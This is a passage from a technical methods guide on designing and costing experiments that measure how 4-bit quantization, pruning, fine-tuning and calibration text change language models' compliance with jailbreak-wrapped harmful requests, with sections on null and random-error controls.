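| Builds | Fraction | Resolution | Sets of responses | Sets of judgements | Cost, plan's models | Cost, very large models |
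|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | All | Full | 128 | 256 | $640 | $19,000 |
| 32 | Half | VI | 64 | 128 | $320 | $9,600 |
| 16 | Quarter | IV | 32 | 64 | $160 | $4,800 |

The last column uses Mills's price and assumes that the models need eight H100s, each build takes 80 GPU-hours, and every 1,000 responses take 20 GPU-hours. At AWS's price, the 64 builds would cost about $36,000.

The 32-build design uses the defining relation I = BCSQPF, which gives it resolution VI. Two-factor interactions share columns only with four-factor ones, so the team can estimate all 15 interactions between pairs of build factors. In the 16-build design, each of those 15 shares its column with at least one other. In all three designs, interactions between a build factor and language or judge share no column with other two-factor interactions, because every build is tested with every language and judge.

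Published results rule out aliasing at least three of the 15 with anything that might be large:

- **Bit-width × pruning.** In the factorial by Nema and colleagues, every model that they pruned after 4-bit quantization collapsed.
- **Size × quantizer.** Kadadekar's refusal losses under GPTQ ranged from 12 to 68 points between models, and size is one of the ways in which those models differ.
- **Pruning × fine-tuning.** Nema and colleagues found that their repair training had no measurable effect on uncompressed models, although it cut the perplexity of one pruned model by 97%.

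A poorly chosen set of 16 builds can confound two of these interactions with each other. For example, under I = BPQS = BCFQ = CFPS, bit-width × pruning has the same column as size × quantizer. A better choice is I = BCPS = BFQS = CFPQ, which confounds bit-width × pruning with calibration text × size, size × quantizer with bit-width × fine-tuning, and pruning × fine-tuning with calibration text × quantizer. But nobody has shown that the three interactions confounded with the ones of interest have only small effects on safety. The 32-build design is therefore the sensible minimum here, and the 16-build design is suitable only as a first screening that the team intends to extend.

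The order of the steps and the reuse of fine-tuned weights can each spoil any of these designs. The team should fix the order as fine-tuning, then pruning, then quantization, since 4-bit models survived pruning when it came first. All 64 builds could come from just two fine-tuning runs, one for each size, but the estimated effect of fine-tuning would then rest on only those two runs. A separate run for each fine-tuned build avoids this and takes little compute with small adapters. The repair training that Nema and colleagues used took about two minutes per model on one GPU.

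### The five-factor study, step by step

The main prompt set has 500 harmful requests, each inside a jailbreak, and 200 harmless requests written in the same style. The harmless requests show whether a build that looks safer just refuses more requests written in this style, harmful or not. In Kaya's study, the 4-bit Llama that complied with fewer jailbreaks also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that resembled them. A separate set of 200 prompts is used only in the pilot. Native speakers check every Swahili translation before any model is tested on it.

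The model generates one reply per prompt at temperature 0, with a limit of 512 tokens. Kaya's limit of 128 caused problems because it cut off many replies that had opened like a refusal and then begun to comply. The judge and the human labeller disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that reached the 128-token limit and on 12.9% of the others.

**Pilot.** The team makes one 4-bit build of each model size for the pilot only, and runs these builds and the unmodified models on the 200 pilot prompts to find types of jailbreak that the unmodified models answer only some of the time, say 10% to 50%. It should select whole types, not individual prompts, because a prompt chosen for an unusual result will often give an ordinary one next time. Kaya's results show why the pilot prompts must stay out of the main test. Qwen3-4B's 4-bit build seemed to have a large shift towards compliance on 200 development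 prompts, but on 400 new ones the shift was only 3.8 points and not significant after correction.

The team also uses the pilot to set the rule for collapsed builds. Nema and colleagues measured perplexity on 20 short samples in about 30 seconds per model, and the results correlated at 0.985 with perplexity on the whole test text. The team can run this check on every later build before generating responses. One of Kaya's GPTQ builds failed so badly that the failure would have been obvious at once, and keeping some layers at 6 bits did not fix it. A build that passes may still be unsafe, because the check detects only broken text.

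**Registration.** After the pilot, the team publishes its plan with a date. The outcome is harmful compliance in percentage points, with the language model as the main judge. There are three planned contrasts:

1. The main effect of bit-width.
2. The interaction between bit-width and language.
3. The interaction between bit-width and judge.

Holm's method corrects for testing three hypotheses, and all other tests are exploratory, including the test of the interaction between calibration text and language. The plan should also cover what happens if the judge agrees poorly with human labels. Kaya set a minimum agreement (kappa) of 0.60 in advance. Agreement was only 0.50 and 0.52 for two of the three models, so Kaya reported the human-label results first for that test.

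**Unmodified references.** Both 16-bit models answer all 700 prompts in both languages, and both judges score the replies. The references need no building.

**Main design and replicates.** The team makes the eight builds twice, drawing a new random sample of each calibration text the second time. Changing only the seed may have no effect, as Nema and colleagues found when they repeated their 4-bit builds with three seeds. The team runs the 16 builds in random order so that a software update partway through doesn't affect only the builds at one bit-width.

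The table shows what the second set adds, assuming that builds vary by 3 points overall and by 1 point separately in each language, and that labels differ between cells on 15% of prompts.

| Standard error | 8 builds | 16 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-width | 2.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Bit-width × language | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |

With 16 builds, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a roughly 6-point bit-width effect and a roughly 4.5-point interaction with language. These figures account for the three tests and for estimating the variation between builds from only eight pairs.

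**Stopping rule.** Before looking at any contrast, the team calculates the standard deviation between builds of the same recipe. If it is above 4 points, the team makes a third set of eight builds. It then analyses the contrasts once and stops, whatever the result. Because the decision to add builds depends on the noise and not on the size of an effect, it barely changes the false-alarm rate. Adding builds until bit-width became significant would raise that rate a great deal.

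If the third set isn't necessary, its budget can pay for a follow-up that runs the eight recipes with AWQ in place of GPTQ, provided the software can write AWQ at 8 bits. This would show whether a loss comes from having fewer bits or from GPTQ. A few of the original builds should run again alongside the new ones.

**Human labels.** People label 200 responses to harmful requests from each of six groups (16, 8 and 4 bits, in each language), sampled in two phases as described earlier. Two people label each response without knowing which build produced it. A smaller sample can test a judge overall but not in each cell. Lukassen and colleagues had two experts rescore 61 answers and found close agreement with the judge, but those answers covered 18 configurations, with only three or four for each.

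| Stage | Builds | Responses | Judgements | Human labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2 | 1,600 | 3,200 | | $14 |
| References | 0 | 2,800 | 5,600 | | $15 |
| Main design | 8 | 11,200 | 22,400 | | $80 |
| Replicates | 8 | 11,200 | 22,400 | | $80 |
| Third set or follow-up | 8 | 11,200 | 22,400 | | $80 |
| Checking translations | | | | 900 | $900 |
| Labelling responses | | | | 2,400 | $2,400 |
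| Total | 26 | 38,000 | 76,000 | 3,300 | $3,569 |

More than nine-tenths of the money pays for human work, even without counting the researchers' own time, so the total depends far more on the assumed $1 per label than on the GPU price. If the team paid AWS's H100 rate for all 136 GPU-hours and the faster hardware saved no time, the GPU bill would rise from $184 to about $706, which is still less than the cost of checking the translations.

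The human labels are also the weakest part of the plan. In the earlier invented example, sampling 200 responses per build added 1.7 points to the standard error of a difference. For a difference of differences, it would add about 2.4 points. Confirming a 5-point interaction with human labels would require about 600 responses in each of the four 8-bit and 4-bit groups and cost another $3,200. A team with a larger budget should spend the extra money on human labels first.

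CAFE, a tool by Lukassen and colleagues, counts the configurations before a run, estimates the time and cost, and warns if there are too few prompts. So far it builds only full factorial designs, but its developers plan to add fractional ones.

### The same money spent one change at a time

The main design and its replicates cost about $160. A one-at-a-time plan would start from a baseline, such as the 8-bit build of the large model with English calibration text, tested in English and scored by the classifier. It would need three more recipes, each changing either bit-width, calibration text or size. The team could reuse the baseline builds to test another language and another judge. For the same money, the team could build each of the four recipes seven times.

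| | Factorial | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 16 | 28 |
| Responses | 22,400 | 24,500 |
| Judgements | 44,800 | 29,400 |
| Standard error, bit-width | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Standard error, bit-width × language | 1.1 points | no estimate |

The two plans measure the effect of bit-width about equally well, because the one-at-a-time plan requires less spending on judging, which leaves money for more builds. But the one-at-a-time estimate applies only to the large model with English calibration text and English requests. That plan doesn't include testing a 4-bit build in Swahili, so half of the group's question would remain unanswered at any sample size. If builds made up nearly all of the cost, the budget would cover 16 builds under either plan, and the standard error for bit-width would be 1.6 points in the factorial plan and 2.4 in the one-at-a-time plan.

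### If computing is cheap, why not run everything?

A team studying these five factors should run the complete design, since the half-fraction saves only $18. Even the 64-build study costs only $640 with models of this size.

The argument fails when builds are expensive or factors have many levels. Four bit-widths, four quantizers, four calibration texts, four sizes, three amounts of pruning and three fine-tuning datasets make 2,304 builds. At about $10 each, including responses and judgements, they would cost $23,000 before any replicates. Computing prices can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that GPUs without a long contract had sold out.

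Cheap computing doesn't lower the cost of human labels, which already dominate the budget. A team also still needs a design, because extra builds don't separate factors that the team has confounded.

### Testing only the chosen configuration

A developer who has already chosen one build doesn't need to test the other seven to make a decision about it. Testing that build against its original in both languages, with both judges, costs about $17 by the plan's figures, not counting any human labels. Kaya recommends comparing each 4-bit build with its original, since nothing in that study predicted which builds would shift. A factorial can't replace this test, because the file that people download may be less safe than the factorial's average effects suggest.

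The single test is less useful if the build fails. In the eight invented rates used earlier, the 4-bit build with text B complied with 34% of harmful requests in Swahili. A single test would reveal that rate but not how to reduce it. The factorial shows that changing the calibration text would lower the rate to 20%, and going back to 8 bits would lower it to 10%. A developer who doesn't have enough memory for 8 bits would know that switching to the other text removes more than half of the damage.

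The developer of an open model also doesn't choose the configuration, because other people quantize the weights. To advise them, for example on a minimum bit-width for Swahili, the developer has to compare recipes. A company that serves one fixed build to all its users can use the direct test alone, as long as it repeats the test whenever the build changes.

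## Controls that test what an estimated effect means

Suppose the five-factor study finds that its 4-bit builds comply with harmful requests 6 points more often than its 8-bit builds. The design balances calibration text, size, language and judge, so none of those explains the difference. But this result doesn't show that having fewer bits makes a model less safe. Quantization changes each weight by a small amount, and the full set of changes is the rounding error. Going from 8 to 4 bits makes this error larger and also changes its pattern. Another 4-bit quantizer would produce a different pattern, so if the pattern caused the increase, a build from that quantizer might be as safe as the 8-bit ones.

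VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, analyse the same problem in medicine. If surgeons differ in skill, "surgery" has several versions with different effects, and assigning patients to surgery at random doesn't change that. Researchers can estimate the effect for each surgeon, or the average over the surgeons patients will get. For quantization, the equivalent is the average effect over the 4-bit builds people actually use, which a study with one quantizer doesn't estimate. The version can also affect one outcome but not another, so two 4-bit builds with the same accuracy may still differ in refusals.

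### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya designed a study to test whether the size or the pattern of the rounding error changes refusals. It covers three chat models, each rounded to 4 bits by the plain method and compared with its 16-bit original on the same prompts. The models continued a reply from a supplied compliant opening in one setting, and received a jailbreak and wrote the reply from the start in the other. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in points, as scored by the judge.

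| Who begins the reply | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| The model | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8) and −10.3 points (−14.0 to −6.2) were significant in the preregistered tests. The six changes average −0.7 points, so reporting only the main effect of bit-width would have missed both.

Qwen2.5-3B's rise is 19.4 points with human labels, compared with 6.2 with the judge's. The gap is partly due to the cut-off replies mentioned earlier. Kaya counted a cut-off reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to give the content, while the judge tended to require the content itself. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, because the human estimate has a very wide interval, from 6.0 to 33.4 points. The judge had found neither reply harmful in 393 pairs, and Kaya labelled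 only 25 of those pairs. Each labelled pair therefore represented almost 16 prompts, and a single pair with one harmful reply could move the estimate by 2.8 points. Kaya was also the only human labeller, but did not know which build had written each reply.

Llama-3.2-3B's drop has no human labels, but a second judge, Llama Guard 3, also found one, of 7.2 points.

### A build that should change nothing

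*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) defines a null control as a condition in which researchers expect no effect. If they measure one, something is wrong with the experiment or with their assumptions. CAFE's null control was a final step that returned the answer unchanged. Kaya's was an 8-bit build, which hardly changed how well the model predicted ordinary text.

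Kaya ran the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B twice on 100 prompts and got identical replies. Most of the 8-bit builds' replies were worded differently, and the judge's labels changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model. But the rate of harmful compliance changed by at most 1.2 points, which is within the noise. In the same setting, the labels for Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build changed on 18.5% of prompts, while its rate of harmful compliance didn't change. Counting every changed label as damage would have shown a large effect there.

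*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) offers a simple model of why this happens. Let *m* be how far a decision is from the boundary between two answers, and suppose that quantization adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. The chance that the decision changes is then

*P*(change) = Φ(−|*m*|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 16% for a decision one σ from the boundary and 2% for one two σ away. In tests on reward models, which score other models' answers, at least 89% of the changed decisions were within two σ. Borderline decisions can change in either direction, so the changes mostly cancel in a rate.

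An 8-bit build is still a real change to the model. On Blagojevich and Sunderland's 9B model, one 8-bit build changed 51 of 2,400 decisions, while restarting the server changed none with the 16-bit model and 5 with that 8-bit build. This contradicted their prediction that 8-bit rounding would change no more decisions than a restart. Researchers can therefore use an 8-bit build to test whether a slight change to the weights changes the rate, and a restart to test whether the software does.

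A null can also depend on the build. When Blagojevich and Sunderland ran a 4-bit build of the 27B model on three server instances, two of the three pairs differed on 22 decisions each and the third pair on 4. A team should therefore restart the quantized build as well as the original, and more than once. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) applies the same principle to measuring models' internal refusal signals, comparing each bit-width with a null from the same quantized model.

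A positive control is a modification with a known effect. For example, a copy of the model with its refusals removed should comply with harmful requests far more often. If the test barely detects that difference, then finding no effect for a 4-bit build is only weak evidence that the build is as safe as the original.

The null result at 8 bits makes it unlikely that unstable labels alone caused the two shifts. But 8-bit rounding errors are about 17 times smaller than 4-bit ones, so the result can't show whether any error as large as the 4-bit one would have caused the same shifts.

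### Random errors of the same size

To test that, a researcher can add artificial errors as large as the real ones. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for general performance. In the BLOOM family, random errors did about as much damage as real 8-bit rounding of the weights and activations, while in the LLaMA family they did much more.

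Kaya ran such a control for refusals. Kaya first built *W* + *E* as an ordinary 16-bit model, where *W* is the original weights and *E* is the 4-bit rounding error. This model has the same rounding error as the 4-bit build but doesn't use the 4-bit file format or arithmetic. Refusals shifted by +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama-3.2-3B, close to the shifts in the real 4-bit builds, so the format and arithmetic were not the cause.

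For each model, Kaya then made three controls by shuffling the values of *E* within each group of 64 weights, and three more by replacing *E* with random noise of the same size.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled (three draws) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise (three draws) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
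| Average of the six controls | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Both averages are close to zero, so neither model seems to have a strong general tendency to comply more or less often when something disturbs its weights. This was worth measuring because random errors can change the compliance rate. Suppose the tendency to comply is normally distributed across prompts, and a model complies with 15.9% of them. Adding noise with half the standard deviation of that distribution would raise the rate to 18.6%, because more prompts lie just below the threshold for complying than just above it.

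Kaya classified both shifts as "rounding-specific" by a rule set in advance. The real builds differed from the average control by +5.8 and −9.1 points, and both intervals excluded zero. But those intervals include only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and treat the six controls as fixed. The Llama controls had a standard deviation of 5.0 points, so if the real rounding error were another random draw, its result would be at least as far from their average about 15% of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B the figure is about 5%. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only in the two cases that had already shown a shift, which makes an extreme result more likely.

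The controls therefore show that the size of an error doesn't determine the direction of the shift. They don't show that rounding affects refusals more than other errors of the same size, since individual random errors changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by as much as 7 points. The shuffled errors lowered its compliance by 4.8 points on average, about half the shift caused by the actual rounding error, so the mix of values in the error may matter as well as their positions.

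Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, needed more than one random control to interpret how 4-bit rounding affects position bias, a model's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list. In a small Qwen3 model, rounding raised this bias from 0.15 to 0.53 on their scale. Random noise of the same size gave 0.15 in one draw and 0.37 in another. If they had run only the first draw, the whole increase would have seemed to depend on the pattern of the error, but the second draw suggests that size alone could explain more than half of it.

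Real rounding error can also be far more damaging than random error of the same size. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tested whether models could still continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Accuracy was 0.001 when the activations were rounded to 3 bits, but 0.681 when noise of the same size was added instead. Randomizing only the signs of the real error gave about the same result as the noise.

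### Reversing and scaling the error

The error −*E* is the same size as *E* but changes every weight in the opposite direction. If only the error's size mattered, *W* − *E* would shift the model in the same direction as *W* + *E*. *W* − *E* shifted Qwen2.5-3B by −3.0 points and Llama-3.2-3B by +3.7. Neither shift is clearly different from zero, but both clearly differ from the real build's.

Half the difference between the two shifts estimates the part that depends on the error's sign, and half their sum estimates the part that doesn't:

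| | Depends on sign | Does not depend on sign |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | (6.2 + 3.0)/2 = +4.6 | (6.2 − 3.0)/2 = +1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 | (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3 |

General damage to the model would appear in the last column, and it could account for up to a third of Llama-3.2-3B's shift.

Kaya also halved and doubled the error. This dose-response check tests whether more of the supposed cause produces more of the effect.

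| Multiple of the real error | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| ½ | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| 1 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 2 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The steady trend makes it unlikely that one odd build or a sudden collapse at 4 bits explains the shifts. It is weak evidence about whether rounding differs from other small changes to the weights, because such changes often have roughly proportional effects. The effects of a random error might well reverse and scale in the same way.

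The half-size error lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.8 points but changed its prediction loss by only 0.005, about an eighth of the change from the real build. Teams that check builds by perplexity would probably have missed it.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found a similar dependence on pattern in a larger model, though for a harmless preference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on lists of numbers written by a model with a preference for pandas. The trained models named the panda as their favourite animal 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 17% for models without that training. One 4-bit quantizer raised the figure to between 61% and 67%, and another lowered it to between 28% and 30%, although the two quantizers' errors differed in size by only about 4%. When they shuffled the first quantizer's errors, the preference had between 0.22 and 1.58 times its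 original strength, depending on how they did the shuffling.

When Masud and Shefa instead taught the preference through text that mentioned pandas, the same treatments changed the preference much less. Some trained behaviours may therefore survive rounding better than others, but the two kinds of training also changed the weights by different amounts, which could explain the difference.

Neither study found an internal measurement that could replace testing the model's behaviour. Both quantizers preserved more than 99% of the weight change from Masud and Shefa's training. The internal refusal signal Kaya measured in each model moved in the expected direction in both builds whose behaviour had shifted, but also in builds whose behaviour hadn't changed.

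### What this means for a factorial

Other quantizers also produce real rounding errors, but in different patterns. The table shows the shift under each of these quantizers, measured in the setting where the same model's plain 4-bit build had shifted.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Plain rounding | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
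| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | failed build | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

At 4.50 bits per weight, the change in Llama-3.2-3B's compliance ranged from −10.3 to +1.0 points, depending on the quantizer. The effect estimated by an experiment with the levels "8-bit" and "4-bit" would therefore have depended on which quantizer it used. Plain rounding with smaller groups stores 5.00 bits per weight, the same as Q4_K_M, and it changed Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by +4.1 points, so a larger bit budget doesn't explain Q4_K_M's result on that model either.

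A team that treats the five Llama builds as a sample of all 4-bit builds would estimate an average shift of −5.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −15 to +4. The plain build clearly reduced compliance, but these results can't show that 4-bit rounding in general does so. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, since nobody chose the five formats at random.

Bit-width is therefore a poor factor on its own. To support a claim about bit-width, an experiment should include quantizer as a second factor, crossed with bit-width where the software allows it, and report the shift for every combination of model and quantizer. If the quantizer uses calibration data, replicate builds show how much the pattern matters within one recipe. Plain rounding produces only one build from a given set of weights, so the conclusion applies only to that build.

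The five-factor study uses only GPTQ, so its "effect of bit-width" is the effect of going from 8-bit to 4-bit GPTQ. The optional follow-up with AWQ would support a general claim about bit-width better than a third set of GPTQ builds would. The team can run the matched controls only for cells where it finds a shift. These controls don't require much computing, since Kaya's logged runs took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

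### The prompts and models behind an estimate

An estimated effect also depends on the prompts used to measure it, even when the weights stay the same. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build complied 14.5 percentage points less often than the original on the 200 prompts where Kaya first noticed the drop, and 10.3 points less often on 400 new ones. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the drop was 5.0 points. When Kaya reran the 400 prompts with a supplied opening, the drop was only 1.3 points, which is within the noise.

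The models all had 3 or 4 billion parameters and came from two developers, so the results may not hold for larger models or other families. The main tests used deterministic decoding (temperature 0), whereas most chat services sample. When Kaya sampled replies with supplied openings, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B received different labels on 18.9% of prompts. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build differed on 19.4%, so almost all of those differences would have appeared without quantization.

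Plain 4-bit rounding lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with one set of jailbreaks by about 10 points under deterministic decoding.

### Controls for other modifications

**Pruning.** The matched control removes other weights of similar size. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sorted the weights in each matrix into ten bins by size, counted how many the real pruning had removed from each bin, and randomly removed the same number of other weights from that bin. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used a similar control in a safety study. This control works when pruning removes a small, targeted set. If a method removes the smallest half of all weights, no others of that size remain for the control to remove. The change can still be reversed or scaled, because pruning changes a weight *w* by −*w*. The reversed build doubles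 the weights that pruning would have removed, and the half-dose build halves them.

**Fine-tuning.** A random change of the same size as the fine-tuning update is a poor control, because changes of equal size can do very unequal damage. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found that one such random change cut a model's accuracy on school maths problems from 60% to 5%. A better control is to repeat the training without the content of interest. Altaf trained on Wikipedia articles, on the same articles with their words scrambled, and on preference data with half the labels swapped. Training a model on text it has generated itself, as in the experiment described at the start, serves the same purpose.

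*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) used both a null control and a graded series of datasets. In the null control, fine-tuning on ordinary data changed the safety score only from 1.01 to 1.00. The graded series had four datasets with the same answers and the same amount of training, but the original model refused their requests at different rates. Scores for the datasets with the lowest and highest refusal rates differed by 0.96 points, so the requests themselves affected the score.

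A team can also scale or reverse the weight change from fine-tuning. In a test on robot-control models, *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) subtracted the weight change for one task. Success on that task fell to 0%, while another task stayed at 100%. Adding the same change left the first task at 50%. Whether the change was added or subtracted clearly mattered, though each figure comes from only 20 trials.

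**Calibration data.** The simplest null comparison uses a second random sample from the same source. *OPTIMA* (2025), which proposes a pruning method, used five such samples. The standard deviation of average accuracy across them was at most 0.18 points, while the method's gain was 1.39 points, so the choice of sample could hardly explain the gain. A safety team would need the same comparison for refusals before attributing a difference between two calibration texts to their content. The repeated builds in the five-factor study already provide this comparison. To test one feature of a text, the team can change only that feature, as in the earlier comparison of exam questions with correct and incorrect answers marked.
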